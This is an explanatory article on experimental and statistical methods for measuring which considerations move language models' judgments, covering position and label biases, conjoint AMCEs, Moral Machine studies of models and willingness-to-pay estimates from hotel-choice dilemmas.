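# What drives judgments in language models: evidence from social-science experiments and measurement

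## What it means for a consideration to move a judgment

Language models are programs that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People now ask them to judge whether an act was wrong, which applicant should get an interview, or whether a patient needs urgent care. The model gives a verdict and, on request, reasons for it, but neither shows which features of the case produced the verdict. Researchers try to identify those features using methods mostly from political science, economics, sociology and psychology, where researchers faced the same problem with human respondents.

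An employee discovers that a colleague has billed clients for work that nobody did, and she asks a model whether she should report the colleague to the authorities. She mentions that the sum is large, that documents prove the false billing, and that she hardly knows the colleague. The model says she should report. The large sum may have decided the answer, or the documents may have, in which case the model would have answered the same way about fifty dollars. Or the model may have picked "report" because the question listed it first and the model tends to pick the first option. A single answer is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't show which is correct.

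A consideration is any feature that could count for or against reporting. To study considerations, an experimenter turns each one into an attribute with a few levels and writes short cases, or vignettes, that differ only in those levels. Here the attributes are the amount (small or large), the evidence (rumour or documents) and the relation to the colleague (stranger or friend), which combine to make eight cases.

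### A judgment as a probability

A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling a die with billions of sides, on which more probable words occupy more sides. A judgment is therefore best treated as a probability distribution over answers, such as 75% "report" and 25% "do not report".

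An early and influential statement of how to measure such probabilities came from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models, 687 with an obviously better option and 680 without one. They defined the "action likelihood" of an action *a* in a case *x* as

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

where *c(a)* is the set of all texts that express a choice of *a*. "Report him", "I would report it" and "Option A" all count towards the same action. Nobody can list every such text, and several companies did not reveal token probabilities to outside users. So Scherrer and colleagues sampled: they asked each question repeatedly, in a fresh context each time, sorted the replies into actions by rule, and took the shares.

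A share estimated from *n* samples has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true probability. If *p* is 0.75, the standard error is 14 percentage points with ten samples, 4 with a hundred, and just over 1 with a thousand. If the model must answer with a single token and the software exposes the token probabilities, one call gives the probability directly. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) reads the distribution over "A" and "B" at the point where the answer would begin. This method doesn't work for a model that writes out its reasoning first, because the final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to generate.

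Temperature changes the token probabilities before one is drawn. It raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/*T*. If the odds for "report" over the only other option are 3 to 1 at temperature 1, they become 9 to 1 at temperature 0.5 (a probability of 0.90) and about 1.7 to 1 at temperature 2 (0.63). As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the likelier token, so a model that gives that token a probability of 0.51 produces the same answer as one that gives it 0.99. Scherrer and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

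Most of their models were uncertain on the ambiguous scenarios, but that result is now dated. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, most of them newer, on 302 of those scenarios, and 19 favored the moral rule in the median case. For most providers, later releases favored it more firmly.

### Comparing a case with itself

A consideration moves a judgment if the answer with the consideration present differs from the answer to the same case without it. Suppose repeated sampling gave these probabilities for the eight fraud cases (the numbers are invented):

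| Amount | Evidence | Relation | Probability of "report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | rumour | stranger | 0.20 |
| large | rumour | stranger | 0.43 |
| small | documents | stranger | 0.75 |
| large | documents | stranger | 0.90 |
| small | rumour | friend | 0.08 |
| large | rumour | friend | 0.20 |
| small | documents | friend | 0.50 |
| large | documents | friend | 0.75 |

For a small fraud by a stranger, replacing rumour with documents moves the judgment from 0.20 to 0.75, a shift of 55 points. Every such effect compares two levels, so "the effect of documents" is unclear unless the alternative is stated. Sauter and Schirmer also measure effects this way, subtracting the probability of breaking a moral rule in the original scenario from the probability in the altered one. One of their alterations replaces strangers with close relations, so that the hostages in a kidnapping become "your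 family". Most of the shifts they found were between 5 and 15 points, and nearly all were towards breaking the rule.

Logs of ordinary conversations cannot provide this comparison. Suppose evidence has no effect on a model's recommendations, and the model recommends reporting 90% of large frauds and 50% of small ones. Suppose also that 80% of people with documents write about large frauds, compared with 20% of people with only a rumour, and the rest write about small ones. The model will then recommend reporting in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% of conversations where the person has documents and in 58% of the others. The 24-point gap looks like an effect of evidence, but it comes entirely from the difference in fraud size.

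Randomization breaks the link between the evidence a vignette mentions and the size of the fraud. If a coin toss decides whether a vignette mentions documents or a rumour, large frauds make up about the same share of both groups, and in this example the gap shrinks to zero. The same holds for anything else in the text, including features that nobody thought to record. But *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation? (2026)* points out that even a randomly assigned conversation affects outcomes through a mixture of measured and unmeasured features, so the effect of the whole conversation may not come from the feature of interest. With only eight vignettes, an experimenter can get exact balance by running each one equally often. Random draws become necessary when there are too many attributes to test every combination, as in conjoint experiments.

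Randomization can't separate the effect of a consideration from the effect of its wording, because a consideration reaches the model only as words. Changing "a stranger" to "a close friend" changes both the relation and the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed in 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of sensitivity to gender. They therefore judge each edit against a baseline of paraphrases that change about as many tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests still showed an effect. A gender bias in guessing occupations from biographies was still clear under the same method. They also recommend comparing probabilities, because comparing only answers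 would miss a fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

How a model is asked for a verdict can affect its judgment more than the story it is judging. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changing how the model was asked for a verdict flipped more verdicts than any other change tested.

### Position, labels and counterbalancing

A position effect is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and a label effect is a tendency to choose it because of its letter or number. Either can look like a moral preference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed this by rerunning an experiment on self-driving cars with failed brakes. The original software had distributed attributes unevenly between the two options. "Case 1" had the larger group of people 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times, with similar imbalances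 for age, sex and fitness, so a model that favoured "Case 1" would appear to have preferences about all of these attributes. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always picked "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly every apparent preference reversed. When they balanced the attributes, one small model chose "Case 2" 99% of the time and most of its estimated preferences fell to about zero. Larger models, including GPT-4, kept several of theirs.

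Counterbalancing means asking each question in every arrangement and averaging the results. If a model chooses "report" with probability 0.85 when that option comes first and 0.65 when it comes second, the average is 0.75 and position shifts it by 10 percentage points in either direction. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that presenting both orders is now standard practice. If the letters stay fixed, swapping the two options changes position and label together, so averaging cancels both effects without showing which one influenced the answers. Separating them requires varying the letters too, so that "report" is sometimes A and sometimes B in each position. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the label usually has a stronger effect than the position, including a preference for "A" across 43 models. Scherrer and colleagues averaged over six forms of each question,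 made from three templates and two orders.

Averaging over answer orders can hide the effect of position. A model that always answers "B" scores exactly 0.50 on all eight fraud cases after counterbalancing, so it looks like an undecided judge whom nothing moves. Even an accurate overall figure may hide changes in single cases. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), rotating the answer options showed that a fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points, yet 7.8% of the items switched between answering and abstaining because of position alone. The difference between answer orders should therefore be reported with the average.

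Some biases also remain however the order and labels of the options are shuffled. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models with 20 moral dilemmas. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and, less strongly, the last option. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost none of either bias, but it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whichever letter stood for the affirmative. The effect measured 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Asking the question both ways ("should she report it?" and "should she keep it to herself?") and averaging the answers cancels this tendency.

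### Odds and logistic regression

Judgments near either end of the scale have little room to move closer to that end. For example, a judgment at 0.95 can rise by only five percentage points. Researchers therefore often work with odds, *p*/(1−*p*). In the fraud table, a small fraud by a stranger has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 with a rumour and 0.75/0.25 = 3 with documents. The odds ratio for documents compared with a rumour is 3/0.25 = 12.

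Logistic regression estimates the odds ratios of several attributes at once. Each sampled answer becomes a row of data, with 1 for "report" and 0 otherwise, and the software finds the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable. The fraud table follows the equation

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.39 + 1.10\,L + 2.48\,D - 1.10\,F$$

where *L*, *D* and *F* equal 1 for a large amount, documents and a friend, and 0 otherwise. For a large, documented fraud by a friend the right side comes to 1.09. Raising *e* to that power gives odds of about 3, hence a probability of 0.75. Raising *e* to a single coefficient gives an odds ratio: 3 for a large amount, 12 for documents, one third for friendship. The large amount triples the odds in every row, but in points it adds 23 for a rumour about a stranger and only 12 for a rumour about a friend. Real answers rarely fit so neatly. If friendship counted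 only when the evidence was weak, the equation would need an extra term for the combination.

The curve also explains why a push can have no visible effect in some cases. Huang models the probability of a choice as σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ converts log odds into a probability, θ is the model's leaning on the dilemma as measured by separate ratings, *m* is the push from the question's form, and *s* sets how sharply the answer switches. If *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1, a slight leaning of 0.1 yields 95% under one form of the question and 27% under the other. A strong leaning of 0.8 yields more than 99% under both, although the push is the same. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was robust, since it barely moved even though 17 of 18 dilemmas lay near its tipping point. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas there, so its flat average is weak evidence of robustness. Similarly, if a model recommends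 reporting in 100% of cases with or without documents, the experiment has not shown that documents carry no weight, and harder cases are needed to test whether they do.

### Models and human respondents

A person who has judged the version with documented fraud will remember it when they read the version with the rumour, and may try to be consistent. Survey researchers avoid this by showing each participant only one version, as Sauter and Schirmer did with their 132 human respondents. They must then compare groups, because they never see how the same person would have judged the other version. A model can judge both versions a thousand times, each time in a fresh context that contains nothing from the other runs.

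Sampling a model's answer to one text a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that model's probability for that text. It doesn't show how another model would answer, or how the same model would judge a fraud in a hospital instead of a law firm. Huang therefore computed uncertainty over dilemmas, since extra calls give "stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom". The spread of a model's answers also differs in kind from the spread of human answers, because a model that says "report" 60% of the time is one system giving both answers, while a 60/40 split in a survey reflects disagreement between people. When Schröder and colleagues collected moral ratings of a man who stops his wife from leaving home, human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.65, and repeated ratings from GPT-4o-mini had one of 0.04.

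Scherrer and colleagues studied models as respondents in their own right, which they distinguished from using models to imitate people. A departure from human judgment is a finding in the first kind of study but an error in the second, sometimes a large one. When Schröder and colleagues changed "shame" to "shave" in "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the model's went from −3.90 to −3.82.

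Imitation also creates a causal problem. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that a model playing a person fills in details the prompt leaves out, and that these details can change with the treatment. A simulated "30-year-old man" may become a serious athlete when a coaching program addresses him in technical terms, so the two arms of the experiment no longer contain the same man. A study of the model's own judgments has no simulated person, but details missing from a vignette can cause a similar problem. If the fraud case omits the amount, mentioning documents may suggest a larger fraud, and part of the apparent effect of evidence would then come from the implied amount. Stating the amount in every version prevents this.

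## The average effect of a consideration

Documents, compared with rumour, may affect a model's judgment strongly when the fraud is large and weakly when it is small. If the evidence, the amount and the relation each have two levels, researchers can list the effect of documents for all four combinations of amount and relation. With nine two-level attributes, there are 256 combinations of the other eight, so researchers usually report an average effect. They estimate it with a conjoint experiment, which randomizes many attributes at once to estimate the effect of each on choices or ratings.

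Conjoint analysis began in market research. Political scientists still rarely used it when Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto worked out which causal effect it can identify in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2013). A survey that compares two fully described candidates shows which one people prefer, but not whether age, party or experience decided it. If every attribute varies at random, researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately.

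### The definition and a worked example

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the answer when one attribute changes level, taken over the other attributes. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, write it in this form:

$$\text{AMCE}_j(\ell,\ell_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\bar Y(\ell,A_{-j})-\bar Y(\ell_0,A_{-j})\right]$$

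Here *j* is the attribute of interest, ℓ is the new level and ℓ₀ is the baseline. *A*₋ⱼ stands for the levels of all the other attributes, and *Ȳ* is the average answer to a case with those levels. The expectation is taken over the distribution from which the experimenter draws the other attributes.

The percentages of "report" answers below are illustrative and belong to a different imaginary model from the one in the earlier fraud table.

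| Amount | Rumour, stranger | Rumour, friend | Documents, stranger | Documents, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 10 | 6 | 50 | 34 |
| large | 30 | 22 | 90 | 78 |

Changing the amount from small to large adds 20, 16, 40 and 44 points in the four columns. The AMCE of a large amount is the average of these, +30. Documents add 40 and 28 points in the small frauds and 60 and 56 in the large ones, for an AMCE of +46. Friendship has an AMCE of −10.

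A marginal mean is the average answer over all cases with a given level. Large frauds have a marginal mean of 55% and small ones 25%, documents 63% and rumour 17%, strangers 45% and friends 35%. Each AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. It is useful to give the means as well because an AMCE depends on the baseline. If the experiment also included an anonymous letter, documents would have one AMCE relative to rumour and another relative to the letter, but only one marginal mean. Marginal means also help when comparing models. A model with 83% for documents and 37% for rumour would have the same AMCE of 46 points, but would recommend reporting the fraud 20 points more often with either kind of evidence.

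### Assumptions and estimation

The difference between two marginal means in the data equals the AMCE only under certain assumptions. One is no carryover, which means that earlier cases don't affect the answer to the current one. A model meets this condition if each case goes into a fresh context, but not if the experimenter puts ten vignettes in one prompt. In a forced-choice design, where the respondent sees two cases side by side and must choose one, the order of the cases must also not affect the choice. Language models often violate this assumption. Randomising the order keeps position bias from favouring any attribute, but the bias still shrinks the estimates. For example, if a model picks the first option regardless of content in 60% of trials, and chooses with an AMCE of 50 points in the other 40%, the measured AMCE will be 20 points.

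The design must also assign levels at random and independently of each other, so that large and small frauds come with the same mix of evidence and relations.

Researchers usually estimate all the AMCEs at once with a linear regression of the answer on indicators for each level. With equal numbers of the eight fraud cases, the regression gives

$$\text{percent "report"} = 7 + 30L + 46D - 10F$$

with *L*, *D* and *F* coded as in the earlier logistic regression. The equation fits single cases poorly. For a small fraud by a friend with only a rumour, it predicts −3%, which is impossible. The coefficients are still exactly the AMCEs. As Molitor and colleagues explain, this follows from independent randomization and doesn't require the attributes' effects to add up.

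The standard errors need more care. In a survey, one person judges several pairs of cases, and those answers resemble each other, so researchers cluster the standard errors by respondent. The calculation then allows any pattern of dependence within a person's answers and treats only different people as independent:

$$\hat V=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(X'X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}X_g'\hat u_g\hat u_g'X_g\Big)(X'X)^{-1}$$

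*G* is the number of clusters, *X* contains the level indicators, and *û* contains the regression's errors. The middle sum multiplies errors from the same cluster together, so the estimated variance increases when those errors have the same sign.

When a single model gives all the answers, clustering by respondent would leave only one cluster, so the natural cluster is the scenario, the underlying story that the attributes modify. Huang computed uncertainty over dilemmas for the same reason. Suppose an experimenter writes the fraud case for 20 workplaces, with eight versions each, and samples every version 100 times. Treating all 16,000 answers as independent would give the 46-point effect a standard error of about 0.7 points. But if the effect varies between workplaces with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for workplaces in general is 20/√20, or about 4.5 points.

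Because extra samples from a model are easy to get, an experimenter may be tempted to keep sampling until a result becomes significant. Molitor and colleagues simulated that practice in a conjoint experiment where no attribute had any effect. They tested one AMCE after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests at the 5% level found a false effect at some point in about 35% of runs, while their alternative tests, designed for continuous checking, found one in fewer than 5%.

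### Interactions and the mix of cases

Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the illustrative table, a large amount adds 18 points on average when there is only a rumour and 42 when there are documents, so the interaction is 24 points. If the regression includes a term for the combination of a large amount and documents, the coefficient on that term is also 24 points.

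The AMCE of amount is 30, the midpoint of 18 and 42, because half the cases have documents. If 90% had them, it would be 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 18 = 39.6 points, even though the model would answer each case as before. Documents add 34 points in small frauds and 58 in large ones, so if 90% of frauds are small, the AMCE of documents is 36.4. An experimenter who draws mostly small, documented frauds will therefore conclude that amount matters more than evidence, while one who draws all levels equally will conclude the opposite. The ratio of two AMCEs, sometimes read as a trade-off rate, also depends on the mix of cases.

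An AMCE therefore depends on both the model and the population of cases. To predict how the model will behave in use, the experimenter should draw attributes in the proportions that occur there, or estimate the interactions between attributes and reweight to match those proportions.

The features that the experimenter holds fixed also help define that population. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, judgments on 37.9% of dilemmas stayed the same under superficial changes to the text but flipped when the point of view changed. An AMCE estimated from vignettes told by the employee herself may therefore not apply when someone else tells the same events.

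### Averages and majorities

Political scientists have disputed whether a positive AMCE means that most people prefer the attribute. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2025) credits Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik with identifying a gap between the AMCE and majority preference. In an example with five voters, two always choose a woman over a man. The other three choose by party and prefer a man if both candidates belong to the same party. Coin tosses set each candidate's sex and party and settle any remaining ties. Being a woman then raises a candidate's chances by 50 percentage points with each of the first two voters and lowers them by 25 with each of the other three. The AMCE is (2 × 50 − 3 × 25)/5 = +5 points, yet three of the five voters prefer a man when the candidates are otherwise identical.

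The AMCE is still the right measure of how a candidate's sex changes her expected vote share, which rises by five points in these contests. It combines the number of people who lean each way with how often that leaning decides their choice, so it can't measure the number of people alone.

The same arithmetic applies to a single model across scenarios. If friendship lowers the rate of "report" by 5 points in 30 scenarios and raises it by 15 in another 20, its AMCE is +3, even though friendship lowers the rate in most scenarios. Stating how many scenarios have an effect with the same sign as the average would reveal this.

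The number of attributes also affects the size of an AMCE. Fu and Li model a person's evaluation of an option as a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights that add up to one. In an experiment that shows only age and gender, people give all their attention to those two attributes, whereas in a real choice they spread it over many more. Fu and Li predicted that effects would shrink, or even reverse, as attributes are added. Data from earlier studies and their own preregistered experiments supported this. In their theory, an effect can reverse because an attribute's weight depends on how much it stands out in a given comparison. They also cite eye-tracking research by Jenke and colleagues, which found that people paid much less attention to attributes as their number grew, though the estimated effects remained mostly stable.

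Limited attention is a theory about people, but adding attributes can also shrink effects for a reason that applies to any respondent. Suppose the three party voters also rank experience above sex, and the experiment adds experience as an attribute with two levels. Sex now decides their choice only when party and experience are both tied, so its effect on them falls from 25 points to 12.5, even though their preferences haven't changed. A model that ranks some considerations above others would show the same decline. An AMCE from a three-attribute fraud experiment may therefore overstate how much the same consideration matters in a detailed case file.

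### The Moral Machine with language models

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which Awad and colleagues asked people around the world how a self-driving car with failed brakes should behave when someone must die. Their 2018 analysis estimated AMCEs for nine attributes. Six describe the people or animals at risk: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to save them.

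Takemoto (2023) ran the first version for language models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. Each model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2" to 50,000 software-generated text dilemmas, except GPT-4, which answered 10,000 because of its cost. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly spared humans over pets, while Meta's Llama 2 showed little preference between species. Llama 2 and both GPT models favoured the larger group, and PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller one. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why, it often replied that fewer people would die.

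The analysis left out replies that chose neither case. These made up about 5% of replies for the GPT models and 20% for Llama 2. A larger Llama 2 model refused almost every time, so the study excluded it. Excluding refusals can undo the randomization. If a model refuses more often when a child would die, the dilemmas it answers no longer have the mix of attributes that the experimenter drew.

A much larger study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models, including the original four, whose results it reused. Most of the newer models judged 10,000 dilemmas, and OpenAI's o1 judged 5,000. The table gives approximate AMCEs for people and two groups of OpenAI models. Where the study reports two slightly different values for people, the table shows both.

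| Direction of a positive AMCE | People | GPT-4 versions | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
| more people over fewer | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| lawful over unlawful | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When every dilemma sets one level against the other, the two rates of sparing add up to 100%, so an AMCE of 0.9 means that the model spared the favoured side about 95% of the time, and an AMCE of 0.6 means 80%. The GPT-4 versions mostly favoured the same side as people, but more strongly. Age was an exception among GPT-4o models, whose AMCE for sparing the young was 0.2, compared with 0.5 for human respondents. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured passengers (−0.4), unfit people (about −0.5) and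 people of lower status (−0.3), the opposite of people's preference in each case.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto summarized each model's agreement with humans by the Euclidean distance between its AMCEs and the human ones (the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences). GPT-4 versions came closest, at 0.6 to 0.8, and Llama models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were at 0.7 to 0.8. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models, 0.9 for open models above 10 billion parameters, and 1.2 for open models overall.

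Newer versions were not reliably closer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's distance doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1, and that of Google's smallest Gemma rose from 1.1 to 2.0 over three releases. Claude Sonnet's fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, then rose to 1.0. The effects of single attributes changed even more. The AMCE for lawfulness was 0.7 in the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and near zero in later ones. In Gemini 1.5 Flash, the AMCE for pedestrians against passengers went from −0.7 to +0.7.

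The distance is a poor guide to whether a model's judgments resemble human ones. A model that answers at random has an AMCE of zero on every attribute. Its distance from humans, calculated from the human values printed for eight of the attributes, is about 1.1 to 1.2. That is no worse than Claude 3 Opus, which strongly favoured humans over pets, and much better than the small Gemma 2 models. Random answers therefore look fairly human on this scale, while strong preferences in the human direction count as error. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distance, so its scores also need to be compared with that of random answers.

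### What survives the Saarland critique

Oh and Demberg, at Saarland University, checked the first of these studies and concluded that its findings were invalid. They reproduced the Llama 2 results almost exactly, then traced them to the uneven placement of attributes described earlier. "Case 1" had the larger group in three quarters of the dilemmas about numbers, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would get an AMCE of about 0.5 in size without reading the dilemmas. In all 24,831 dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, the same side was in "Case 1". The placement was also fixed in dilemmas that set swerving against staying on course. No analysis of those data could show whether a model preferred pedestrians or just preferred one label.

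Besides relabelling the options with letters, Oh and Demberg printed "Case 2" before "Case 1" and, in a separate test, swapped the contents of the two cases. Neither change altered the dilemmas, but each produced very different AMCEs for Llama 2.

After balancing, the preferences of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B differed substantially from those in the original study on many attributes. For fitness and intervention, the direction of the preference was often unclear. Balancing also didn't remove the models' own position biases. GPT-4 chose "Case 2" 59% of the time and "Case 1" 33%, and the rest of its answers were invalid. A strong position bias can hide a consistent response to content. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose "Case 2" in 96% of all dilemmas, but it spared the passengers in 296 of the 298 passenger–pedestrian dilemmas where it chose "Case 1".

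Four open models also answered the balanced dilemmas in sixteen formats. These combined the two sets of labels with changes such as different separators, a question instead of an instruction, and "better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving". Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all sixteen formats for 12.6% of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B for 1.3%, and the other two for almost none. This standard is demanding, because a model whose answer changed in only 5% of dilemmas with each new format, independently, would give the same answer in all sixteen for only 46% of dilemmas. The models also sampled at temperature 0.6, so some answers would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt.

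The results by attribute are more informative. Oh and Demberg used about 1,000 dilemmas per attribute and compared a model's answer to the original prompt with its two answers to a variation, one for each set of labels. They counted a flip unless all three answers agreed, so a model that chose between two options at random would flip 75% of the time. The table shows the average percentage of flips over seven variations.

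| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of people | 30 | 45 | 22 |
| humans or pets | 36 | 56 | 16 |
| social status | 47 | 59 | 45 |
| age | 56 | 54 | 59 |
| fitness | 55 | 59 | 59 |
| gender | 66 | 67 | 70 |

Much of Llama 3.1 70B's remaining instability on number and species came from one odd format, which listed the second label before the first. It caused flips in 73% of the dilemmas about number and 54% of those about species. The other six variations each caused flips in 10% to 21% of the number dilemmas and 4% to 31% of the species dilemmas.

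Oh and Demberg interpret the instability as a failure of moral reasoning. To rule out the simpler explanation that the models couldn't follow the task, they gave them a choice between killing a group and sparing it. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the format. Llama 2 scored 90% and 51%, so its answers with letters were close to chance.

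But a flip rate near chance on gender could also come from a model that gives gender no weight. Such a model has no reason to choose between two groups that differ only in gender, so a change of format can change its choice. Someone who thinks a car should ignore gender would want this result. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also found instability concentrated in ambiguous cases, and models flipped more on dilemmas where their answers already varied between repeated runs. Flip rates therefore can't distinguish a model that fails to weigh a consideration from one that gives it no weight.

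The best-supported of the original findings are the preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. Both persisted in the larger models after balancing, and in Llama 3.1 70B they also persisted through most changes of format. Oh and Demberg ran the format tests only on open models, so it is still unclear whether GPT-4's preferences depend on wording.

The study of 52 models generated its dilemmas with the earlier procedure, so the imbalance may affect its results too. For number and species, position alone could produce an AMCE of at most about 0.5, which is too small to account for GPT-4's values above 0.9. For pedestrians against passengers, position alone could produce any value. The reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash and the differences between Claude models on that attribute may therefore reflect differences in which label the models favour.

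### Attributes found in existing stories

The imbalance in Takemoto's software was accidental, but some studies give up randomization on purpose to use better stories. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, 144 about what caused an event and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible. Two experts marked which factors each story contained, such as whether the harm would have happened anyway. Nie and colleagues then estimated an AMCE for each factor as the difference between the average answers to stories at its two levels. GPT-4, ChatGPT and the first Claude were much more accepting of inevitable harm than the other models. No model clearly favoured harm as a side effect over harm as a means to an end, although the distinction matters to people.

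These stories are richer than randomly generated dilemmas, and their original authors wrote them to vary one or a few factors. But when stories from different papers are combined, the factors can be correlated. If amount and evidence were linked in the illustrative table as they were in the earlier conversation logs, with large sums in 80% of documented cases and 20% of rumoured ones, the difference in means between documented and rumoured cases would be 64 points instead of 46. A regression that includes the amount can reduce this error, but this kind of correction is only possible for factors that the experts marked. Five two-level moral factors give 32 combinations, with about two stories for each, so a difference in plot or wording between a few stories can easily be mistaken for the effect of a factor.

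## The weight of one consideration against another

In the illustrative fraud experiment, documents had an AMCE of 46 points and a large amount had one of 30. The difference depends on which levels the experimenter chose, so it doesn't show that evidence matters more than money. If "large" had meant €500,000 instead of €50,000, the second figure would probably have been higher. To find out how many euros weigh as much as documents, researchers have to put both considerations on one scale, and economists have a standard model of choice for this.

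### From choices to a rate of exchange

Suppose a language model must choose which of two fraud reports an investigator should take up first. The random utility model gives each report *i* a utility

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad V_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots$$

*V* is the part of the utility that the attributes *x* explain, each with its weight β, and ε is a random part that stands for everything else. The respondent chooses the option with the higher total. If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing option *i* is

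$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

With two options, this is a logistic regression on the differences between them.

If documents add 2.0 to *V* and each €1,000 adds 0.04, a documented fraud of €10,000 and a rumoured fraud of €60,000 both have *V* = 2.4, so the model picks each half the time. If the rumoured fraud involved only €35,000, its *V* would be 1.4, and the model would pick the documented one with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. Documents weigh as much as an extra €50,000, since 2.0/0.04 = 50. When the money is a price, which lowers utility, economists reverse the sign of this ratio and call it willingness to pay.

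The ratio is more useful than the coefficients because the coefficients also reflect how random the answers are. Doubling the temperature would halve both coefficients, to 1.0 and 0.02. Each attribute would seem to matter half as much, but the ratio would stay the same, so documents would still be worth €50,000.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a language model picks tokens by a rule mathematically identical to this model of choice. The logits (the scores a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities) take the place of *V*, and the temperature sets the size of the random part. Researchers have to infer a person's *V* from choices, but they can read *V* directly in open-weight models, whose parameters are public. But the identity holds for any text a model produces, including nonsense, so it isn't evidence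 that *V* depends consistently on the attributes.

The trade-off rate assumes that documents add the same utility at every amount, which was false in the illustrative table, where amount and evidence interacted. The rate also becomes unstable when its denominator, the utility added by each €1,000, is small. If each €1,000 added 0.004 instead of 0.04, documents would be "worth" €500,000, mostly because the model responds so little to money.

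### What models pay for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied this method to models acting as travel assistants. They took seven attributes from a 2015 study of hotel guests in Hong Kong, combined them into 480 rooms, and paired the rooms at random into 240 dilemmas. Prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They told each model that the user relied on it to make all decisions, and required it to answer "A" or "B". The table shows the estimated willingness to pay, in Hong Kong dollars, when the prompt gave no details about the user.

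| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| wine and beer in minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| one floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

All three models put more weight than the guests on club access and cancellation, and less on the view. Llama's values for club access and cancellation warrant caution. Its estimate of HK$1,874 for club access extends a straight line beyond the data, since no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. It's safer to conclude that club access usually outweighed any price difference on offer.

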